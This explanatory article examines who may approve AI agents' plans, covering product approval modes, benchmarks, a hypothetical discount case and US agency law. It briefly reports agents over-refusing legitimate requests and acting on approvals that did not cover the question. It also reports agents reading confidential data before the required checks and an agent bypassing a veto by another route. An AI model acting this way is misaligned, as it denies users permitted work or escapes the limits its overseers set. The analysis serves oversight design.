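# Human approval of AI-generated plans: authority, scope, provenance and contestability

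## Approvals in AI agent workflows and the terms they involve

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, email or payment services. Because those steps have effects outside the conversation, most companies that sell agents build in points where the agent stops and waits for a person to say yes or no. A yes is an *approval* (or sign-off), and the person who gives it is the *approver*. An approval can apply to one command or to a whole *plan*, meaning the steps the agent proposes to take and the assumptions they rest on.

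An approval is evidence that someone agreed, but it doesn't establish whether that person had the right to agree or what the agreement covered. Both are harder to determine with AI agents than with ordinary software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a division of roles, in which one party asks for the task, a model picks the actions, the program that runs the model holds the passwords, and another service receives the resulting request. Conventional applications tie permission to a logged-in user and a particular operation, but an agent may go through several rounds of planning and reading between the user's request and the operation that finally runs.

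### From a goal to an action

Users mostly give an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose user wants a report based only on approved records, which one particular person should receive once it has passed review. The assistant retrieves the records, drafts the report, submits it for review and sends it. To do this, it must process the records either locally or through a hosted service, which would send them to another party. The request doesn't specify which to use. Although both options produce the same report, permission for one does not necessarily cover the other.

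Agents fill gaps like this one with assumptions. An *assumption* is something the agent treats as true or permitted without having been told so or having checked. An agent could do little without assumptions, since no user specifies every file, recipient and date in advance.

To take a step, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A host program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which may then revise the plan. Software can insert a person between the request and its execution. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers who build on its Claude models, the host calls a function that the developer has supplied and waits for the answer, indefinitely if necessary. The person can approve the request unchanged, change the arguments first, refuse and give a reason, or approve and have the software remember a rule so that later matching requests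 skip the prompt.

### Where the agent stops for a person

The mildest kind of stop is when an agent asks a question about an assumption. Anthropic distinguishes these questions, such as which database a new project should use, from requests for permission, such as permission to delete files. The model writes the questions as multiple choice with two to four options, so the person can only choose among answers the agent wrote unless the developer adds a free-text field.

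*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should check with their users, makes the same distinction. "Which of the two files do you mean?" asks for a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for permission. In practice, agents blur the two. Pochampally had eight models work on small tasks with simulated tools, and whenever a run ended in a question, he sent the fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action." There were 227 such runs. In 120 of them, a yes fully answered the question, and the agent then acted in 117. A bare yes could not fully answer the other 107 questions, yet the agents still acted on 75% of those that asked for both permission and a missing fact, 65% of those that suggested a different course, and a third of those about when to act.

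A second kind of stop comes before any work begins, when the agent submits a whole plan. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and in most configurations it cannot edit anything until the user approves. xAI's *Plan Mode* works in much the same way, and its agent can switch into planning on its own when a task looks ambiguous. Claude Code's approval prompt lets the user accept the plan and have a second model check the later actions, accept it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. A user who accepts the plan therefore also decides who will check the agent's work as it carries the plan out.

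Approval can also apply to a single action, such as one command, file change or message. Most products do not require approval for every action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform for running scientific computing jobs with coding agents, gives a typical example. In its "approve" setting, reading needs no permission, and the agent may edit files inside the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before every job submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

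An agent requests wider access when it needs to go beyond the limits set on its work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for its coding agent Codex, describes a sandbox that sets technical limits on what Codex can access and an approval policy that determines when Codex must ask permission. By default, Codex can edit files in the current workspace but has no network access, and it asks when a command needs to go beyond either limit.

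The last stage is the release of a result. In programming, this is done through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that enters the shared code only after review. Some projects require a set number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when Copilot's agent writes the pull request, approval from the user whom Copilot asks for a review does not count towards that number, and another reviewer has to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count towards the required number if the project turns the feature on. A project's rules therefore determine whether an approval counts, and they may exclude a person's approval while accepting a program's.

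### How common each form is

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products as of April 2026. They use "runtime approval" for any mechanism that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. Fifteen of the 21 products have such a mechanism, but only five of the 59 papers propose one.

Within that group, approval of single commands or calls dominates. Most of the 15 products work this way, among them Claude Code, ChatGPT's Actions and the general-purpose agent Manus. For the other forms Wang and colleagues name examples and give no totals:

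| What the person approves | Products named | Research systems named |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of related operations | none | IsolateGPT |
| A whole plan | Devin | ACE |
| A file change, shown as a before-and-after comparison | Claude Code, Devin | none |
| Wider access | Gemini CLI, Codex | none |

The table lists examples and is probably incomplete, since Claude Code also has a plan mode. Devin's file comparison takes place on the pull request, so it is also the release check. The forms do not include clarifying questions.

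A second survey, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), found a similar pattern. It examined 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Three of the proposed systems rely on asking the user in real time, while four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. The two surveys count different things, so their figures can't be combined into one estimate, but companies seem to rely on human approval far more than researchers study it.

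How often a person actually gives that approval is much less certain. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation. Michael and Roesner used the products and found that Claude's chatbot, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking. According to the browser log, the software had marked the step as needing no approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions there. Claude Code's default has also changed since April. As of late November 2026, current versions start interactive sessions in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions in place of the user. Wang and colleagues had taken the industry's convergence on human checks as large-scale proof that such checks are more reliable than automated ones. That argument looks weaker now that Claude Code, one of their main examples, uses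 automated checks by default.

Models also stop to consult the user less often in practice than their stated choices suggest. When Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked what should happen, they often chose to consult the user. When given the same scenarios as tasks to carry out, all ten consulted the user less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the sharpest drop, from 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

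### Authority, grant, scope and authorization

*Authentication* means proving who someone is, for example with a password or a company login. It is necessary but not sufficient. Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for a particular person or task.

*Authority* is the right to decide a given matter under an organisation's rules or the law. It is easily confused with technical ability. A clerk with access to the payments screen can pay an invoice of any size but may have the right to pay only small ones. Codex's two layers are technical controls. The sandbox limits what the agent can reach and the approval policy sets when it asks for approval, but neither establishes whether the person who answers has the authority to approve the action. Security researchers often use the word more narrowly. Zhou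 and Zhang, for example, use it to mean the range of resources that a user, agent or service may access and the effects it may produce.

A *grant* is the part of a person's authority that they hand to an agent for a task, together with its limits. Nobody can grant more authority than they hold. An approval given during the work may confirm a step within the grant or, on Zhou and Zhang's definition, expand the grant. Expansion becomes a problem when software lets any approval expand the grant, because the software then in effect treats whoever gives the approval as holding the missing authority. Surapani and colleagues' list of threats includes users who, through carelessness or malice, issue instructions beyond their own authority.

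*Scope* is the action, target, amount, agent, purpose, period and number of uses that an approval covers. The term has a narrower meaning in OAuth, the standard that lets one online service act on a user's account at another. An OAuth scope that permits sending email typically doesn't specify the recipient, subject or task. Some designs go further and release authority in stages as the work proceeds.

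An action has *authorization* when the rules that govern it permit it. Approval may be one condition for this, but it is not always necessary or sufficient. Reading a project file may be authorized without anyone's approval because a standing rule allows it. A payment may have a sincere, well-documented approval and still be unauthorized because the approver had no right to approve it. Zhou and Zhang treat "grant" and "authorization" as synonyms, which works well enough except when someone approves something they had no power to grant.

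### A three-year renewal

The following case is invented. A sales analyst at a software company asks an AI agent to prepare a three-year renewal for an existing customer, at a list price of $200,000 a year. Under the company's rules the analyst may grant discounts of up to 10%. The agent looks through the files, drafts an offer and presents a plan. The plan rests on five assumptions:

1. The customer wants a three-year term.
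2. A 20% discount is allowed.
3. The customer's usage records may go to an outside pricing service.
4. The contact on file is current.
5. The offer should go out this week.

The analyst clicks "approve" once.

The list price over three years is $600,000. The plan includes a $120,000 discount, but the analyst may grant at most $60,000, so half of the discount exceeds the analyst's authority.

No one in this example acted maliciously. The analyst was properly authenticated under their own name and did approve the plan. The company's systems may well accept a 20% discount from this account and send the records too. The agent could have stopped at several points to ask about the term, request permission to share the records, or check one last time before sending the offer. It stopped only once, to ask for approval of the whole plan, so that one approval now has to cover all of those decisions.

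Four questions follow from that click:

- **Who may decide?** The discount exceeds the analyst's limit, and a right to grant discounts does not obviously include a right to send customer data to another company.
- **What did the approval cover?** It might extend to everything in the plan or only to the preparation of a draft, and it is unclear whether it would still hold if the agent revised the price or sent the offer a month late.
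- **What can anyone show afterwards?** If the sales director asks, the company may need to establish which version of the plan the analyst saw, and whether the 20% was visible in it.
- **Who can object?** The analyst may say they never meant to agree to the discount, the company may want the offer back, and the customer may want to know why its usage records went to a pricing service.

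## The right to decide, and how an approval can go beyond it

The analyst who approved the three-year renewal had a working login, a plan that looked sensible and an approval button. Whether the analyst also had authority over the plan's contents depends on what "authority" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

### Four meanings of "authority"

Besides the *right to decide*, "authority" can mean *technical access*, the ability to make something happen in the software; *competence*, the knowledge needed to judge whether a decision is good; or the *power to stop*, the practical ability to halt an action before it takes effect.

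In the renewal, four different people could hold the right to approve a discount, the access to enter it, the knowledge to judge it and the ability to stop the offer. Suppose the company's rules let the sales director approve a 20% discount. The director may have no login for the quoting tool, may never have dealt with this customer, and may be on a flight when the offer goes out. A temp in sales operations can perhaps edit any quote, but has no right to set a price, little idea what a good price would be and no way to recall a quote after it is sent. A pricing specialist in finance may see that 20% is too generous but have no say in the decision. The engineer who runs the mail server can stop the offer from being sent, but has no right to approve it, no login for the quoting tool and no view on the price.

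Agents make it especially easy for people to get access to things they have no right to use. Zhao and Lin (2026) point out in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of whether agents can work out if a request is allowed, that a company's agent typically has far broader access than any one person who uses it is entitled to. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it holds power on behalf of many parties and uses it for someone who lacks the right. This can happen without any dishonesty if an employee asks for more than they are entitled to.

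A setting's name isn't a reliable guide to what an agent can access, either. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and determines who could cause each one in three coding agents. OpenCode's "Plan" setting restricts direct file editing, but the agent could still cause the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary "Build" setting because it kept its command line. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number fell from 552 to 76.

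A person with the right to decide may still be unable to use it well. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop. The EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have authority as well as competence, and by "authority" it seems to mean mostly this ability to refuse or stop. Conversely, a critic in a research team may spot a problem but have no authority to halt the work, as Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*.

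Zheng and colleagues also treat authority as specific to an action, so the right to propose something is separate from the right to approve it. The company's rules don't stop an analyst from proposing a 20% discount to the director, so the analyst's click is valid as a proposal. The problem arises when the software treats it as final approval.

### Why one yes may not be enough

The case that approvals of agent plans tend to exceed the approver's authority rests on three premises:

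1. An approval makes an action legitimate only as far as the approver had the right to decide it.
2. An agent's plan bundles decisions that belong to different people.
3. The interface collects one yes from whoever is present.

If all three hold, the approval can legitimise at most the decisions in the plan that the approver has the right to make. If *D* is the set of decisions in the plan and *R* is the set of decisions the approver has the right to make, this is the overlap, *D* ∩ *R*. The approval may legitimise less, for instance if the approver misread the plan.

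In the renewal, *D* contains the five assumptions. The analyst can plausibly settle the term, the contact and the timing. The decision to send usage records to an outside service probably belongs to whoever is responsible for customer data. The analyst can approve a discount of up to 10%, but that does not validly approve the first ten points of a 20% discount, because the customer receives one offer at one price. The decision to offer 20% lies wholly outside *R*. The analyst's approval could support a different offer, at 10%, but the agent would have to draft it afresh. The three decisions the analyst had the right to make are of little use until someone settles the price.

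### Does an approval need a right behind it?

Almost by definition, an approval covers only what the approver has the right to decide, since nobody can grant more authority than they hold. Surapani and colleagues suggest that anyone reviewing an agent system should ask whether a non-expert can tell from the approval screen "what authority they are lending". The law may still hold a company to an unauthorised deal if the company later accepts it or had led the customer to believe that the approver could agree to it. Even then, the company's own rules did not permit the discount when the approver clicked.

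A better objection is that organisations delegate tacitly. If the director has told the analysts to stop asking about renewals at a 20% discount, the analyst probably has the right to approve them by now, whatever the policy document says. This is a fair point against inferring authority from an organisation chart, but the premise still holds, since the analyst's approval is valid because the director passed the right on. The harder problem is finding evidence that the director did so. An agent that reads the deal history can't tell whether the director reviewed and approved each of twenty such discounts, and so kept the decision, or let them all through without looking, and so may have handed it over.

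Influence explains how a decision came out, but it does not settle whose approval the company has agreed to stand behind. This answers a further objection, that the real decision-maker often has no title. Zheng and colleagues separate formal authority from effective influence, and note that whoever controls which options appear can shape a decision without having the final say. By that standard, the agent has a good deal of influence over the discount, since it put 20% in the plan.

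### Do plans really mix decisions with different owners?

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 259 works on AI systems that build things such as documents, designs and software. It concludes that decisions about creative preference, validity in the subject area, consequential action and final release can each need a different decision-maker. A model does not gain the right to make a decision by being correct or certain about it.

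Even a single step can contain two decisions. Zhou and Zhang write that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. The analyst may read the customer's usage records every day but have no right to send them to a pricing service.

Zhao and Lin built 100 business tasks, each decided by one question. In 26 the question is whether the agent has the right record or person, and in 15 it is whether an existing authorization covers the action. In another 21 it is whether the person whose data is at stake has consented, and a colleague's approval cannot replace that consent. Because the tasks were constructed, the counts show how varied the questions can be, but not how often they arise at work. Many plans probably belong to one person, such as a developer tidying up their own project. The premise looks sound for plans like the renewal, but none of these authors measured how common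 such plans are.

An agent may also need permission to read information. In 42 of Zhao and Lin's tasks, the rules restrict what the agent may read. For example, an agent that has to pay an invoice to a new recipient should confirm that the company has verified the recipient before it opens the confidential bank details. Some agents fetched the verification result and the bank details together, found that verification had failed, and correctly refused to pay, but they had already read the details. Premature reading made up 78.3% of all violations in the cases where the request was not allowed, while wrong decisions after the agent had gathered enough evidence made up only 9.3%. This matters particularly for plan approval because an agent reads files to draft its plan, so the approval comes too late to authorize that reading.

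### Whom does the interface ask?

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi et al., 2026) traced the code of four related open-source programs that connect language models to chat channels and tools. None of them gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do, and the study found no check that compared an action with the user's permissions. One program, SecLawAI, passed on only a chat number and the sender's first name, which is neither verified nor unique. Another, IronClaw, kept a proper identifier internally but dropped it before the message reached the model. OpenClaw, the best known of the four, made these omissions deliberately. Its security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator, which is reasonable for personal use but a poor fit for a sales department.

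*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that current communication protocols for agents can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted the legal authority behind it. It proposes a legal registry of agents as the remedy. Researchers have mostly studied other aspects of approval. Wang and colleagues surveyed products that pause for human approval and classified the mechanisms along six dimensions: what the person approves, how finely, when the prompt appears, which answers it allows, how it limits fatigue and how much it shows. None of these dimensions covers who approves or with what right.

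All of this can be avoided. GitHub already lets projects discount an approval from the person who assigned the work to its agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes an "Escalate" step, which suspends the agent, sends the decision to a person, agent or workflow with higher authority, and resumes the agent only when an answer arrives. In the paper's example, the step triggers when a plan exceeds a risk threshold. However, a plan can be safe and still be outside the approver's authority.

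The third premise is true of many systems today, but designers could build systems where it doesn't hold. The conclusion would then change, because the right person could approve each part of the plan.

### Would sending each decision to its owner stop the work?

An agent that finishes a draft in minutes could spend the rest of the week waiting for approvals. Constant prompts are also a serious safety concern, because people stop reading them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) requires a grant for every effect an agent has, but still treats the burden of interruptions as a primary measure of a good design.

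One of its principles, comparing how much authority each workable plan needs, suggests a solution. The agent preparing the renewal could offer 10% and calculate the price on the company's own machines, so that the analyst could approve everything alone. If the customer needs 20%, someone else approves two of the five assumptions and the analyst still approves the other three.

Agents don't do this sorting very reliably on their own. Zhao and Lin ran each task in two versions, one where the request was allowed and one where it was forbidden. The request was the same in both, except for small differences in two older tasks, and an agent passed only if it handled both versions correctly. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs. Part of the problem was excess caution, as the two GPT 6.2 configurations explicitly refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. Siu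 and colleagues had found the same pattern in ten models from the spring of 2026. When they told the models who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, the average pass rate on similar pairs rose from 5.8% to 49%. Blocking every forbidden action would have raised it only to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out many allowed requests.

Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to perform on 12 tasks with restricted records, without revealing what the checks would find. Pass rates rose from between 30.6% and 86.1% to between 97.2% and 100%. The sample is small, and someone has to write the list of checks. Still, if a company writes down its discount limits and names the person who releases customer data, an agent can probably sort most of a plan correctly and ask people only about the rest.

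The objection still applies even when the owner is unavailable and delay is expensive. If the customer's contract lapses on Friday and the director is on leave, the company needs a deputy with the right to decide. It has to appoint that deputy in advance, because clicking "approve" does not give the analyst that right.

### Splitting authority over an action

A company that wants to repair this has to know which power it is moving around. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, offer a way of taking the powers apart. All three work for Havenlon, a security company, and they use "authority" for any power that changes what can happen, legitimate or not. They distinguish nine such powers, of which four bear most directly on approvals:

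| Power | What it does | In the renewal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Settles whether the rules permit an action | The 10% limit for analysts | Whether anyone has agreed to this particular offer |
| Approval | Affirms one concrete request | The analyst's click | Whether the rules permit the request |
| Policy decision | Applies the current rules to the case | The quoting tool compares 20% with the limit | Who may change the rules |
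| Veto | Blocks an attempt along one path | The director rejects the quote in the tool | Whether the offer can leave by another path |

A policy decision may be only advice. If the quoting tool shows a yellow warning at 20% and then lets the analyst continue, it has made a policy decision but cannot veto the quote. A veto blocks only the route it applies to. If the director rejects the quote in the tool, the agent can still email the same offer from the analyst's account. To prevent the offer altogether, the refusal would have to cover every route the agent or analyst could use to send it.

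Wu and colleagues then work out who could make the action happen at all. They say a group has *execution authority* over an action if it can bring the action about without a decision from anyone outside the group. The group is minimal if no smaller part of it could do the same. When the quoting tool only warns, the minimal group is the agent and the analyst. If the tool holds the quote until the director releases it, the minimal group also includes the director. An administrator who can raise the analyst's limit creates another route that doesn't need the director. And if the analyst can log in as the director, the minimal group is two again, because Wu and colleagues count parties under common control as one. When they applied the method to their own company's protocol, the ordinary route needed five independently controlled parties, but a route that began by replacing a certificate needed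 only three.

Chen and colleagues used much the same idea to measure OpenAI's Codex. With approvals switched on, Codex could reach 597 outcomes, 279 of which required the user as well as the agent. With full access, it could reach all 599, and the agent could bring about every one alone. Full access therefore added only two outcomes, but it removed the need for the user in nearly half of those Codex could already reach.

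These methods are good at exposing checks that people can bypass, but they can't establish whether the right person is doing the checking. In Chen and colleagues' count, the "user" is whoever sits at the keyboard. Similarly, a group of three still counts as three if one member is the wrong director.

### When policy, software and practice disagree

Finding the person with the right to decide can be hard even in a well-run company. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that a company describes itself in five ways, or domains, and that nobody can safely delegate a decision to an agent unless all five agree on who has the right to make it. The social domain covers roles and informal influence, the business domain the company's vocabulary, the process domain its formal procedures, and the machine domain its code and permissions. The real-world domain is the outside situation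 the company must respond to but does not control.

Shariff illustrates this with a hypothetical discount case. A consumer-goods company lets a country manager approve discounts of up to 10%. Larger discounts need the regional director's approval, and those above 25% also need approval from finance. The company has just promoted someone to regional director, but the sales teams still take difficult deals to the previous director, whom they trust but who no longer has any formal authority over prices. The company hasn't updated its pricing software to reflect the promotion, so the software would block the new director from approving a deal that the policy allows the new director to approve. Urgent deals get verbal approval, which someone records in the system afterwards. The effect on profit becomes visible only months later.

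The departments also disagree about what a discount is. Sales measures it against the list price, and finance measures it against the price after standard terms. Suppose standard terms had already brought the renewal from $200,000 a year down to $180,000, and the agent offered $165,000. That is 17.5% off the list price but only 8.3% off the price after terms, so an analyst with a 10% limit would have the authority to approve the offer under finance's definition but not under the one sales uses.

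Shariff argues that an agent configured from the software's role table would not reflect how the company really makes decisions. The account is not entirely consistent. In one passage the software may still list the previous director, while in another the person who decides in practice has no formal authority in the system. If the software still lists the previous director, the problem is arguably worse, because software and practice then match each other but not the policy, and no error message would appear.

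Shariff proposes a score for how far practice has drifted from the documented rules. It would combine a comparison of recorded and actual approvers, an analysis of who meets and writes to whom, and interviews with staff. Shariff acknowledges that nobody has validated the score yet.

The case partly supports the objection about untitled decision-makers. The previous director may well have better judgement, but has no right to approve the plan. An agent that learned from old emails to accept the previous director's approval would be relying on an invalid one, and an agent that followed the role table would turn away the person who does have the right. The company can solve the problem by correcting the table or by formally handing the decision back to the previous director, but the agent should not make that choice.

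### Checking the approver separately

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a rule for payment systems: "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority." All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the design they describe, and one is its chief executive.

In that design, a person with authority gives an agent a band within which it may act alone, for example payments to known suppliers below a set amount. Blackburn and colleagues think that asking a human to confirm every transaction would make the delegation meaningless. Outside the band, say for a new payee or a larger sum, a person has to approve, and the system separately checks that this person has independent authority for the transaction, meaning a right of their own in the organisation's authority record. Receiving the prompt does not give them that authority. The record specifies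 who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long, and whether several people must agree.

A slightly simplified version of the test for letting an action through is:

*may execute* = *identity* ∧ *authority* ∧ *compliance* ∧ *scope* ∧ *approvals* ∧ *budget*

The symbol ∧ means "and", so every condition must be true. A genuine approval cannot make up for missing authority. Authority and compliance are similarly separate. Putting a director's payment on hold for extra checks does not remove the director's authority, nor does a clean compliance result give an analyst that authority.

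In the renewal case, the system would look up the analyst, find the 10% limit and reject the analyst's approval. The director's approval would count, but only for this exact offer. The agent's standing limits would stay the same, so the next 20% discount would need the director's approval again. This is stricter than Zhou and Zhang's definition, under which an approval may also expand the agent's grant.

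Blackburn and colleagues' commercial interest matters more for judging their design than for judging the rule. They support the design with an illustrative scenario, whereas the rule follows from the first premise of the argument. A company could apply a basic version of the rule with a table of names and limits. The table would be the weak point, because if it were as out of date as the one in Shariff's example, the check would reject the new director and might well accept the old one.

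## How the law treats an approval given without authority

A company's discount limits are rules for its own staff, and customers usually can't see them. If the three-year renewal goes out at 20% off and the customer accepts, the customer will assume it has a contract. Whether it does depends on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. This section describes American law, and details vary between states.

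In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. In the renewal, the company is the principal and the analyst is its agent. Blycha and colleagues point out that an AI agent is not an agent in law, so the AI agent here is neither principal nor agent. The main legal question is therefore what the analyst had the power to do, whether or not software was involved.

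### Actual and apparent authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the standard summary of the American rules, people act with *actual authority* when they reasonably believe, from what the principal (here, the company) has conveyed to them, that the principal wants them to act that way. An analyst who knows about the 10% limit can't reasonably believe that the company wants a 20% discount, but probably can if their director has said to stop asking about such discounts.

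The case is harder if the analyst is new and nobody told them about the limit. The company supplied the AI agent whose plan treats the 20% discount as permitted, so the analyst could argue that the company conveyed its wishes through its own software. That argument seems weak if the plan labels the 20% as an assumption, and stronger if the software presents it as company policy.

*Apparent authority* exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal, here the company, said or did. A company can create it without meaning to, for example by putting the analyst in charge of the account and honouring the analyst's earlier quotes. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, adds that it can never arise solely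 from the acts of the supposed agent. An email from the analyst's account saying "I can approve 20%" therefore does not establish apparent authority by itself, whether the analyst or the AI agent wrote it.

Unlike the Restatement's definition, the jury instruction also requires the customer to have relied on the appearance of authority to its detriment. A customer that turned down a competitor's offer in order to accept the renewal would probably meet both tests.

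The company therefore probably has a binding contract, at $480,000 over three years, if it has honoured similar discounts from this analyst before and the customer had no reason to suspect a limit. It probably doesn't if an earlier contract said that discounts above 10% need the director's signature, or if the analyst had mentioned the limit on a call. Until the customer accepts, the company can usually withdraw the offer.

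Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. It ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the person has actual authority. In Shariff's example of the newly promoted regional director, a customer who had dealt with the previous director for years might still be able to hold the company to that director's word if nobody had announced the change.

Whether the company could send the customer's usage records to the pricing service depends on its contract with the customer and on data protection law. None of the above makes the transfer permissible. Apparent authority protects outsiders who rely on an appearance of authority, and this customer may not have known that its records were leaving the company.

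### What the analyst owes

An agent has a duty to act only within their actual authority, so the analyst may be answerable to the company even when the discount binds it. The company's loss is at most $60,000, the part of the discount above 10%. It could be nothing if the customer would have refused to renew at 10% off, because the company would then have missed out on the renewal income. An AI agent's suggestion of the figure doesn't enlarge the analyst's authority, though it may affect how much anyone blames them.

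If the discount does not bind the company, the analyst may be liable to the customer instead. Under another section of the Restatement, a person who makes a contract in someone else's name implicitly promises that they have the power to do so. If they don't, the customer can claim its loss from them, unless it knew they lacked authority.

### Adopting the deal afterwards

A company can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called *ratification*. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* defines it as affirming someone else's earlier act, so that it takes effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. Only someone who could have approved a 20% discount in the first place, such as the director, can ratify the renewal. The director can do so in words or through conduct, for instance by knowingly keeping the customer's payments. Ratification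 must cover the whole transaction, so the director can't keep the three-year commitment and strike out the discount.

Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, a principal ratifies acts only by making "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve them, with full knowledge of all relevant events. The California Civil Code's *Section 2314* lets a principal rescind a ratification only if the principal had imperfect knowledge of the material facts or did not give proper consent.

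Someone who approves an AI agent's summary has that knowledge only if the summary, however short, includes the material facts or the approver already knows them. Suppose the agent sends the director a weekly digest that includes the line "Three-year renewal signed, $480,000", and the director replies "Great, approved." The total is correct, but the digest omits the list price and the discount. A director who doesn't already know them can't tell that the analyst exceeded the limit, and on the wording of the jury instruction the reply doesn't ratify the deal. If the line had read "20% discount, above the analyst's limit", the reply probably would have ratified it.

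The outcome is less clear if the digest linked to the full offer and the director never opened it. The Restatement protects principals who did not realise that they lacked material facts. But its commentary lets a court find that principals took that risk if they knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, and they ratified without doing so. The Ninth Circuit applied this in *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), where the plaintiff argued that five companies had ratified an unlawful text message sent by a marketing firm. The companies won. Some of them had benefited from the marketing without knowing about the unlawful texts, and the court reasoned that commonplace marketing did not give them a reason to investigate.

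By the same reasoning, a bland summary of a routine renewal probably gives the director no reason to investigate, while one that mentions a "pricing exception" might. A vaguer summary therefore makes it easier for the company to disown the deal later, even though the company controls the software that writes the summaries. The customer's main protection is apparent authority, which doesn't depend on what the director knew.

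A reply of "approve everything from this week" is weak for another reason, since a ratification should identify the conduct it adopts.

The analyst's own click was not a ratification, because it came before the offer went out. The Restatement requires disclosure for advance consent in one situation that resembles plan approval, when a human agent asks the principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The agent must disclose the material facts, and the consent must concern a specific act or an ordinary type of act. An AI agent owes no such duty, so the analyst has no complaint against it under this rule if the plan made the 20% hard to notice.

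### When the government is on the other side

Suppose the customer is a US federal agency, and a programme manager there accepts the renewal. The manager has a senior title and runs the project that uses the software. In a private company, those facts would be strong evidence of apparent authority, but apparent authority generally does not bind the federal government.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government. They hold written appointments, called warrants, and can bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. Courts have sometimes found that an official had implied actual authority because making contracts was an integral part of the job, but an official who merely appears to have authority cannot bind the government.

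The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Idaho farmers applied to a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat, and told the local committee acting for the insurer that 400 of those acres were reseeded winter wheat land. The committee assured them that the whole crop qualified, and the insurer accepted the application. After drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay because its published regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court ruled for the insurer by five votes to four. The majority held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority, even if the representative is unaware of this. Justice Jackson agreed in dissent that people should be scrupulous in dealing with the government, but argued that the government should be equally scrupulous in dealing with them.

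The regulation does provide a way to repair such mistakes. It calls an agreement that fails only because the government's representative lacked authority an *unauthorized commitment*, and allows ratification under conditions that go well beyond knowledge of the facts. Under its long-standing text:

- The government must have received, or be going to receive, a benefit from the work.
- The ratifying official must have the power to make such a contract.
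- The contract must otherwise have been proper.
- A contracting officer must find the price fair and reasonable.
- Money must be available now and have been available when the commitment was made.

The rules also normally call for legal review. Until ratification, the software company has no contract, however sincerely the programme manager said yes.

In private dealings, the risk of an approval given without authority tends to fall on the company that created the misleading appearance of authority, while in federal contracting it tends to fall on the outsider who believed it. A seller whose AI agent collects approvals from federal customers therefore needs to check each person's warrant before treating an approval as a sale.

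### A user's permission on someone else's platform

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity concerns users who had the right to approve an AI agent's actions, at least for themselves. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon.com when a user tells it to. Users agreed to this, but Amazon did not. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its AI agents and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store (Amazon, 2025).

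Amazon sued Perplexity days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that used code instead of a lockpick, and complained that the agent degraded customers' shopping experience, according to the Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of threatening user choice. Its legal argument was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

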